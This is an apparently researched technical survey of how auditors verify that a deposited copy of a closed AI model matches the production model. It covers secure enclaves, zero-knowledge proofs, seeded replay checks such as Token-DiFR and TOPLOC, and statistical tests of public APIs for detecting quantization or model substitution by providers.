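In 2026, Google put a closed commercial model into an enclave for outside evaluation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on August 27. The pilot aimed to keep test questions secret. An evaluator who sends questions through an ordinary API reveals them to the developer, whose later models might then train on them. A developer that hands over its weights, meanwhile, risks losing control of them. In a double-blind evaluation, neither party sees the other's material.

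The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on outside auditing of AI companies, tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) ran a second test with its own private prompts about content harmful in Singapore.

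Both used a rented machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor that encrypts memory and one NVIDIA H100 GPU in its protected mode. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange and ran code only after both sides had approved it. Each party checked the enclave's signed report and sent its own material over encrypted connections. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the evaluators never saw the weights and that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

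The machine attested to its software, which included PySyft, Google's libraries for running Gemini, and the layers beneath them. Google streamed the weights into the enclave as it started up. Trask and colleagues do not describe a weight hash in the signed report, or any test of whether these were the weights that Google's customers were using. The pilot is evidence that a developer and an evaluator can keep secrets from each other, but the evaluator still had to trust Google about which model was running.

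The paper reports weaknesses in the set-up. The plan was for each party to read the other's code, or at least to confirm that any hidden parts could call only approved functions. But some of Google's inference code went uninspected because it contained proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the builds require private signing keys, although the source is open and Google publishes the expected measurements.

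Finally, Google, which developed the model and operated the cloud, also signed and verified the attestation report through its own services. That may be acceptable for keeping a benchmark out of training data, where the main worry is an accidental leak. It would be a poor basis for ruling out deliberate substitution, because the company being checked would be helping to run the check.

In a small preparatory trial in 2024, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, as a stand-in for its own, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied questions from a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues report that the sample had five rows. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*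 describes the trial as the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organizations. Because the model and questions were public, the trial did not show that either party would trust an enclave with something valuable.

The pilot with Gemini did show that, and Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing overhead. They put that overhead at less than 5%, a figure they took from NVIDIA and did not measure. The largest models will also need many protected machines working together, which the team names as its next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

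### Studying a model's internals inside an enclave

The Gemini evaluators sent prompts and got results back. Researchers who use a deposited copy want more, including the activations inside the model. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank with which Tlaie and Farrell have both worked, has designed an enclave for this purpose. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how researchers could use it to record activations, steer the model, see which of its specialized parts handle a given input, and calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output. The enclave would limit and monitor outgoing data, since enough activations could reveal a good deal about the weights.

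*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar design, in which a standard interface passes on such signals without exposing the raw weights. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production. The research interface still had to be built and tested.

Pour Demain tested part of the idea on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves and published McCann-Sayles and Verma's account, has an interest in the results. Turning on the enclave's protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% when it ran with vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute, and slowed another, unnamed model by 38.3%. Without the tool, GLM-5.1 slowed by 6.7%, within the usual range of 5 to 7% for ordinary inference.

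Vllm-lens causes a larger slowdown because of how it collects activations. Normally the main processor records the instructions needed to produce a token, and the GPU replays the recording at a single command. Vllm-lens has to run its own code at each layer, which a replay would skip, so it turns the recording off. The main processor must then send hundreds of separate instructions per token. Protected mode encrypts the link between the two processors, so each instruction takes longer to send. Turning the recording off without loading the tool slowed the unnamed model by 33.1%, which accounts for nearly all of the tool's slowdown.

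Those percentages don't include a larger slowdown from the research tool, vllm-lens. Without the enclave's protection, the same unnamed model took 0.445 seconds in the standard set-up and 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, about three and a half times as long. Neither slowdown seems prohibitive for a host that serves researchers instead of millions of customers, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better-designed tool to recover some of the lost speed.

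They also say that an auditor using such an enclave knows it is testing "the correct weights". An attested weight hash would let the auditor confirm that the enclave holds the file both sides agreed on. It would not show whether that file is also the production model, and this could not be tested with GLM-5.1 because it is an open model.

### The trust that remains

Attestation requires trusting other parties, above all the chip maker, instead of the developer. If the secrets inside a chip leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, someone could sign a false report that passes every check. The lowest layers of software are also closed-source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every user of the hardware, which makes it hard to target one victim, and that a verifier can refuse outdated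 versions.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on enclaves from several vendors, so that each verifier can choose which to trust. This makes it harder to fake a match but easier to steal the weights, because breaking any one enclave could expose them. A developer worried about theft would therefore want fewer vendors than a host worried about substitution.

Enclaves are meant to work even if the cloud operator is dishonest, unless it colludes with the chip maker. In practice, the operator may still supply some of the software or verify the reports, as Google did. A verifier that wants to be independent of the operator has to do that work itself or give it to another party.

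Physical access is a more serious problem for production machines. Researchers have published several kinds of attack on enclaves, and someone who can handle the hardware has more ways to attack it than someone who can only send it commands. The design of *Attestable Audits* relies on memory encryption and isolation to keep out an attacker with physical access. But the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure an entire system. It urges providers to let users attest all the software the protection depends on.

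A developer that owns its data center has the physical access needed to tamper with the attestation hardware and, if it is deliberately substituting a model, the motive. Manufacturers can withdraw trust from vulnerable versions after a flaw is discovered, but this doesn't help if only the developer knows about the flaw. Inspections, or keeping the machines in the custody of a separate cloud company, would reduce the risk. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware, with a tamper-resistant enclosure around the chips, that could verify that an evaluation is running on the relevant model without revealing the model. For now, attestation gives strong protection against honest errors such as loading the wrong checkpoint, but its strength against a determined developer depends on who controls physical access to the machines.

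### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptography offers a way to check a reply without trusting any hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. When it answers a prompt, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that shows the committed weights give that reply to the prompt and reveals nothing else about them.

The verifier knows the commitment *c*, the prompt *x* and the reply *y*, but not the weights *W* or the random number *r* used in the commitment. The developer proves that it knows some *W* and *r* for which Commit(*W*, *r*) = *c* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*, where *f* is the model's calculation. A developer running a different model could not feasibly produce a proof that passes. If replies involve random draws, *f* must also take the random numbers as an input, and the developer must not be free to pick them afterwards.

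Checking a matrix multiplication can take far less work than doing it, and matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's arithmetic. To check the claim that matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *D*, a verifier can choose a random vector *v*, multiply *B* by *v*, multiply *A* by the result, and see whether this equals *D* times *v*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion. If the entries of *v* come from a large enough set of numbers (in the modular arithmetic that these systems use), a wrong *D* has almost no chance of passing. Zero-knowledge systems rely on more elaborate checks of this kind, in which the verifier never sees the matrices.

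Cryptographic proofs reduce the verifier's work, but the developer has to do far more work than running the model, because it must also prove that all the intermediate numbers are consistent. Steps other than multiplication, such as converting scores to probabilities, are especially hard to prove. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, while production models generally use rounded fractions, so the developer must either serve a whole-number version or prove a calculation that differs slightly from the one it ran.

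In 2024, an early system called zkLLM took 803 seconds (over 13 minutes) to prove one forward pass, a single run of text through the network, for a model with 13 billion weights. One pass can cover a whole conversation, since the reply already exists when the proving starts. Even so, if proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take about 17 hours. Schnabl and colleagues preferred enclaves partly because such proofs are slow, describing an earlier proof system as "orders of magnitude slower".

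A developer could prove a random sample of its replies instead of all of them. It would publish a commitment to each day's prompts and replies, and an outside party would then pick some at random for it to prove. As with random chunks of a weight file, 500 proofs would almost certainly expose a developer that used another model for 1% of its replies. At 803 seconds each, the proofs would take about 112 hours on a system like the one from 2024, or less than five hours if 24 such systems shared the work. The random choice has to come after the commitment, or the developer could use the right model only for the replies it expected to prove.

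Like an attested hash, a proof covers the weights and whatever calculation *f* includes. It doesn't cover a filter that replaces the reply afterwards unless the developer builds the filter into *f*, which takes more computation. Proofs are most useful to customers and regulators, who are not allowed to see the weights. A host can instead run the recorded prompt through its deposited copy and compare the results, which takes much less computation.

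## Replaying recorded production outputs on the deposited copy

In a replay check, the developer records part of its production traffic, and the host tests whether the deposited copy gives the same replies. Each record contains the full prompt, the reply and the random seed, a number from which the sampling program computes all its random draws. The host picks records at random, runs their prompts through its copy with the same seeds and compares the resulting tokens with the recorded ones. If the weights are the same, nearly all the tokens should match.

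Because the reply already exists, the host can run the prompt and reply through the model and get the scores for every position in one pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe this in *DiFR* as often three to five times as fast as generating the reply.

### Why identical requests get different replies

Computers store a model's numbers to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

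The order varies in practice because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The fastest way to divide the sums among a GPU's cores depends on the size of the batch, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced most of the variation between replies at temperature 0 to this effect. The company's engineers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

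Once two replies differ by a token, the model is continuing two different texts, and the replies diverge further. A host that generated whole replies and compared them with the recorded ones would therefore see many mismatches even if the weights were identical. The host can avoid this by feeding the recorded reply through the copy, so that the copy predicts each token from the recorded text before it.

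Other tests have found similar variation. Across 1,316 single-GPU set-ups, *BlockLock* (2026) reports that replies matched 53% of the time with ordinary batching and 100% of the time with a fixed batch shape. Even a request processed alone did not always give the same output, because the software switched to a different routine for part of the calculation. Outputs can also vary with the type of chip. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs matched exactly, but the older A100 gave raw scores that differed from the H100 scores by about one part in ten million.

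### What deterministic code changes

Programmers can make the order of additions independent of the batch. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. However, a test workload that took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a loss of up to 52% of throughput for Llama-3 models in SGLang, another serving program. The slowdown may be much smaller for a developer that writes its own code, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes deterministic routines with minimal overhead.

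If the developer used such code in production, the host could require outputs to match exactly instead of deciding how much difference to tolerate. It would still need the same type of chip and software versions as the developer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents routines that relax the chip requirement for part of the calculation. They give identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips for a model's linear layers, which are large matrix multiplications.

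Developers may not need deterministic code if they log enough detail. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified serving software and found that results repeated bit for bit when five things stayed the same: the chip type, the exact weights in their production format, the way the model was split across GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Different chips of the same type gave identical results. Results did not repeat for a few quantized models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

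Cankaya also built a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on ordinary processors. It reproduced every intermediate number in the tested parts of a small Qwen model, so a host might not need the developer's hardware. The program doesn't yet handle models that send each token to a few of many specialized parts, as most leading models do. The developer would also have to give the host any custom code that affects the arithmetic.

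Exact replay removes the excuse that a mismatch was only rounding. It doesn't show that the developer's log contains the replies users actually received.

### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") for cases where exact repetition is impractical. It relies on Gumbel-Max sampling, a common way of drawing tokens. For each possible token *i*, the serving program uses the seed to generate a random number *g*ᵢ from the Gumbel distribution. It multiplies *g*ᵢ by the temperature *T*, adds the result to the token's raw score, or logit, *z*ᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token exactly the probability that the temperature formula assigns to it.

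A host with the same seed can generate the same noise. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Raw score | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 56% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 34% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | 9% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The first token is the most probable, but with this noise the program picks the second. Without the seed, the host could not object to any of the three. With it, the host expects the second token and can measure how far any other choice falls short. If the log reports token *r*, its score is

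max*ⱼ*(*z*ⱼ + *T* *g*ⱼ) − (*z*ᵣ + *T* *g*ᵣ).

A reported second token scores 0. A reported first token scores 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, and a reported third token scores 1.9.

Rounding usually shifts the raw scores only slightly, so it tends to change which token is chosen only when two totals are nearly tied, and the token's resulting score is small. Quantization shifts the raw scores more. In an honest run of Llama-3.1-8B, excluding tokens that the sampling filters had removed, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12. When the developer's side used a 4-bit version, one in 100 scored above 1.04. A single score of 0.3 would be unusual in an honest run but would prove little, because an honest run of 400,000 tokens also had about 40 that scored above 1.9.

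The host therefore averages the scores over many tokens. It caps very high scores so that one odd token cannot dominate the average. The cap also keeps the score finite when a reported token is one that the host's own filters would have excluded. To set the threshold, the host runs the correct model on trusted machines, in every set-up it would accept, and sees how high the average goes. It might choose a threshold that only 1% of honest batches exceed.

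### How well Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each. The reference configuration used 16-bit numbers. Four others were honest variations with different GPUs, ways of splitting the model, or serving software. The remaining four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of data from earlier tokens, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. Each configuration generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts.

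In most honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched. The lowest figure was about 95%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on different serving software. With 4-bit weights, 92 to 93% of tokens still matched, so counting matches alone would make a poor test. The size of the disagreements separates the cases better. These are the AUC values for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
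|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The results are weaker when false alarms have to be rare. If only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1% are counted, the AUC for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens falls to 0.977, and the test for temperature does no better than chance even at 10,000 tokens. This is because the checker accepts several types of hardware as legitimate, which widens the range of normal scores. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault, including the change in temperature. Giving more weight to rare large disagreements when combining the scores also helped detect some small faults.

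Different serving software caused about as much disagreement in Qwen3-30B-A3B's outputs as the 8-bit cache did, which was enough that the team left software differences out of the main honest baseline for that model. A developer that uses its own serving code should therefore deposit that code with the weights. Otherwise, the host may have to tolerate differences large enough to hide a real change.

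The nine configurations did not include a retrained version of the model, though retraining is the change a host most needs to detect. A patch that alters refusals might leave most other replies almost unchanged, and the results for 4-bit weights don't show how many tokens a host would need to detect it. The team also tested only models much smaller than the leading closed ones, and did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. To replay such replies, the host would probably need the small model and a record of which drafts the large one accepted.

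Token-DiFR resists one simple form of cheating. A test without seeds can measure how improbable the reported tokens are, on average, under the correct model. A provider can defeat that test by serving a quantized model and lowering the temperature until the average looks right. Karvonen and colleagues found that this made the simpler test barely better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

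They also tried the method on five companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B, at temperature 0, where no shared seeds are needed. Groq's outputs were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of those, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A host would therefore have to replay the full prompt exactly as the production system assembled it.

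### Fingerprints of activations

If both models would choose the same token, that token is little evidence of how it was calculated. To get more evidence from each reply, the developer can also log a compressed record of the deployed model's activations, which the host then compares with the activations of the deposited copy.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, with their positions, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. A polynomial encodes the 128 values in 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the layer's full output over the same tokens. The host recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. It rejects the record if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining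 digits differ too much.

When the model and prompt were unchanged, runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A different model had at least 125, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning or a minor prompt change is much harder to detect, and that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions is small.

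Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the host and developer each generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The host then measures the distance between its result and the developer's. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The method needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

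Neither kind of fingerprint shows which model generated the text. A developer could generate a reply with a cheaper model, run the reply through the deposited model and log the resulting activations, which would be genuine. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as evidence of "reconstructability" and not of "generation authenticity". They add that the developer would still have to pay to run the correct model. That weakens the financial motive to cheat but doesn't remove it, because processing an existing text takes less compute than generating one. The expense would hardly deter a developer that wanted to hide how its production model behaves.

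Token-DiFR closes this gap, because text from another model would generally not match what the deposited model produces with the recorded seed. But a developer that controls the log could still make every record pass both tests by running the deposited model on every prompt, logging those replies with their true seeds and activations, and sending users something else.

### Connecting the log to what users received

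A replay check for a deposit could work as follows:

1. For each request, the production system records the full prompt, the settings, the seed, every token the model produced and the text the user received.
2. Each day, the developer arranges the records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root and the number of records.
3. The host then draws record numbers at random.
4. The developer supplies those records with their Merkle proofs, and the host counts any missing record as a failure.
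5. The host replays the records on its copy and publishes the results.

The record must include text that users never see. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which closed model produced a reply, covers hidden prompts, inserted content and hidden reasoning as well as the weights and the sampling rule. Recording both the model's output tokens and the final text also lets the host see where a filter changed the reply.

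As with sampled proofs, the host has to choose the sample after the developer publishes the root. If the developer worries that the host will seek out embarrassing conversations, they can choose the sample using a public source of random numbers that neither controls. The developer must also fix the seeds in advance, for example by committing to a secret key and computing each seed from the key and the request number. Otherwise, the developer could search for a seed that made the deposited copy reproduce another model's reply, which would be easy for a reply of one or two tokens.

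A Merkle tree can show that nobody has changed the log since the developer published the root, but not that the log is complete. One way to test completeness is to send every user a signed receipt containing the hash of the record with each reply. Testers with ordinary accounts could later ask for proof that the log contains their exchanges, with the exact text they received. As in the public logs for web certificates, a receipt for a missing record would be evidence against whoever issued it. The testers would have to look like ordinary customers, and some would need to use the consumer app, since the developer might serve a different model there.

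All of this needs the developer's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) evaluated 50 defenses for AI services and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

Privacy is probably the hardest practical problem, because the sampled records contain real conversations. The developer could log only the conversations of users who consent, but the serving system must then have no way to identify those users, or it could handle their requests differently. Alternatively, the host could decrypt and replay the records inside an enclave that releases only the scores. Users would have to trust the enclave, but no researcher would read their messages. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it would stop outsiders from confirming a guess about a short prompt. The host should replay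 records soon after the developer commits to them, because some customers require quick deletion and a developer could use deletion as an excuse for missing records.

### How many records to replay

If a share *p* of replies came from another model, a random sample of *k* records has a 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* chance of including at least one of them. With 300 records and a *p* of 1%, that chance is 95%. In Cankaya's stricter example, 0.1% of records are false, and a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Recomputing 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about three server processors a day, or at least thirty if they also had to imitate a GPU's rounding.

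Replaying a false record is certain to expose it only if the replay gives a definite yes or no. Exact replay does this, provided that the record contains some trace of the other model's computation, such as a hash of its activations. With Token-DiFR, the host has to recognize the false reply from its tokens, and a single reply may be too short for that.

In a sample of 300 replies, about three would come from the other model. If the host tests each reply separately at a 1% false-positive rate, it should also expect about three false alarms, and it couldn't tell them apart from the real detections. If it instead averages the scores over the whole sample, the 297 genuine replies dilute the effect of the other three to about a hundredth. Karvonen and colleagues note that testing a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens checks the batch as a whole, not each reply in it.

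If the test detects only half of the false replies, the chance of catching at least one in 300 records falls from 95% to 78%, and the host needs about 600 records to get back to 95%. A host could use Token-DiFR as a first test that takes little compute, then rerun the suspicious records exactly, with the original chip type and batch sizes, to separate false alarms from real differences.

Random sampling is poor at detecting a patch that affects only a narrow subject. If the patched model gives the same tokens as the deposited copy on ordinary requests, replaying those requests will not reveal the patch, however many the host draws. A host whose researchers study refusals about chemistry, for example, should draw extra records from chemistry conversations, where a change would affect their findings.

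## Statistical comparison with the public API

A host that gets no logs, seeds or attestation from the developer can still send prompts to the public API, as any customer can, and run the same prompts through the deposited copy. Because both models draw their tokens at random, the host has to compare many replies from each with an equality test, which checks whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution.

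### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test designed for this situation. The test takes several replies to each prompt from the reference model and from the API, with the same temperature and length limit, and measures how far apart the two samples are using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

The MMD depends on a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two replies are. If *P* is the distribution of the reference model's replies and *Q* is that of the API's replies, the squared discrepancy is

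MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)].

Here *p* and *p*′ are two independent replies from the reference model, *q* and *q*′ are two from the API, and E is the average. The first two terms measure how similar replies are within each source, and the last measures how similar they are across sources. If both sources run the same model, the terms cancel.

Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and the kernel is 1 for equal answers and 0 otherwise. The reference model returns "yes" 80% of the time and the API 70%. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.68, two from the API with probability 0.58, and one answer from each with probability 0.62. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02.

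This kernel works poorly on real replies, which are so long that a small sample may contain no two identical ones. Gao and colleagues had the most success with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three of four positions. The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it cannot distinguish two models that use the same tokens equally often at each position but combine them differently.

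Even two samples from the same model will give a discrepancy slightly different from zero. To find how large a discrepancy chance alone can produce, the auditor pools the replies to each prompt, shuffles the labels that say which source each came from, and recomputes the discrepancy. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the original, so 12 out of 1,000 would give a p-value of 0.012. A host could instead draw many fresh pairs of samples from its own copy and measure how much the samples in each pair differ. Gao and colleagues used this method for their main results because shuffling can reduce statistical power.

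### What Model Equality Testing detects

In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and each model continued them for up to 50 tokens. With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text so that it can recognize the text later.) The median hides wide variation between models:

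| Model | Power against 4-bit version | Power against 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

A host can't reuse these figures for its own model. It should quantize its copy and measure how often the test detects the change.

The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights, and it improved only slowly with more replies. This is hardly a drawback for a deposit, since few findings would depend on that difference.

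Fine-tuning matters more to a host. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate, so that each step changed the weights very little. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on one subject evidently changes a model's output on others, so a host might notice it without knowing the subject. But the experiment used one small model and updated all its weights, and a developer might make a much narrower edit.

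In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's API for one model) at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes those weights, so the team could run the reference itself. It accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been: Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed.)

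These results are now history as far as the companies are concerned, and they don't show why an endpoint failed.

### Ranking one reply per prompt

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt many times, which is unlike what ordinary customers do. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one API reply per prompt. Their test works as follows:

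1. The auditor sends a prompt to the API once and to the reference model 100 times.
2. It scores all 101 replies with the reference model. For each token, it finds the token's place in the model's ordering of possible next tokens, with 1 for the most probable, and takes the logarithm. The score is the average over the reply.
3. It records the share of the 100 reference replies that score below the API's reply, breaking ties at random.
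4. It repeats this for many prompts and tests whether the recorded shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If both sides run the same model, the API's reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. A quantized model tends to choose less probable tokens, so its replies would bunch toward one end. To measure the bunching, the auditor sorts the *n* shares from smallest to largest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

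ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²,

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*th smallest share and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where it would lie if the spacing were perfectly even.

Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with Model Equality Testing. They gave each test 100 API replies and varied the share of requests that went to an altered model. Averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, the rank test's power against 4-bit versions of three small models was 39% to 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for Model Equality Testing. Both tests mostly missed 8-bit versions. Hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards were easier to detect, and the rank test's average power against them was 86% to 90%.

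The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting. On one commercial service, Model Equality Testing reported a mismatch every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place. With the space restored, Model Equality Testing flagged only 21% of samples. The rank test had raised few alarms even when the space was missing.

The method needs a reference model that the auditor can run locally. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation because it confines the test to open models. A deposit would remove that limitation for the host.

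### When only some requests go to another model

The tests above work best when every request goes to the wrong model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that substitute another model for only some requests. They mixed replies from 70-billion-weight Llama models with replies from 8-bit versions of the same models. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it falsely flags the correct model.

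The formula for the discrepancy explains the drop. Suppose a share *e* of replies comes from model *Q* and the rest from the reference model *P*, so the API's distribution is (1 − *e*)*P* + *eQ*. The MMD is the distance between the average features of the two samples. For the Hamming kernel, those features are how often each token appears at each position. Mixing moves the API's averages only a fraction *e* of the way from *P* to *Q*, so the distance shrinks by a factor of *e* and its square by *e*²:

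MMD²(*P*, (1 − *e*)*P* + *eQ*) = *e*² MMD²(*P*, *Q*).

In the earlier example, sending a tenth of requests to the second model lowers the share of "yes" from 80% to 79%. The squared discrepancy is then 0.0002, compared with 0.02 when the second model answers every request.

Chance variation in the estimated squared discrepancy shrinks only in proportion to the number of replies. To keep the same power, the auditor therefore needs 1/*e*² times as many replies, or 25 times as many for a 20% share and 100 times for a 10% share. A test that needs 250 replies to catch a complete swap would need about 25,000 to catch a 10% one. If the original test costs $1, the larger one would cost about $100, so money is a smaller obstacle than the provider's limits on requests and the attention so many similar prompts might attract.

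Cai and colleagues also tested simpler ways to detect complete swaps. They trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of full-precision models from those of quantized versions, using 10,000 replies from each version of several models. Accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely differed. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and a system prompt could change that answer.

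Auditors can avoid the dilution by looking for individual odd replies instead of a shift in the average. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a test for auditors who have the reference weights but receive only text from the API. The test is also designed to tolerate honest differences in serving, such as temperatures, penalties for repeating words, and default system prompts, which companies choose themselves and usually don't document.

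For each token in an API reply, the auditor computes the surprisal *s*ₜ, which is minus the log probability of that token under the reference model. It subtracts *H*ₜ, the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point. Summing over the reply and dividing by the expected spread gives a score:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal at token *t*. The auditor then finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero. This absorbs most changes that affect all replies alike. Finally, it counts the replies that still score above 3.

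If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about 0.3 of 200 honest replies would exceed 3. Scores from honest services deviate from that distribution, so Mei and colleagues ran the reference model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set thresholds of 5 to 8 replies scoring above 3. In 200 requests with a 10% substitution rate, about 20 replies come from the other model, and if half of them score above 3, the count passes the threshold. Because each high-scoring reply counts in full, the sample needed grows roughly as 1/*e* instead of 1/*e*², as long as honest replies rarely score so high.

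The team tested the method on 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues also set thresholds for the rank test and Model Equality Testing that tolerated the same honest configurations, and both tests had zero power in the settings they compared. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

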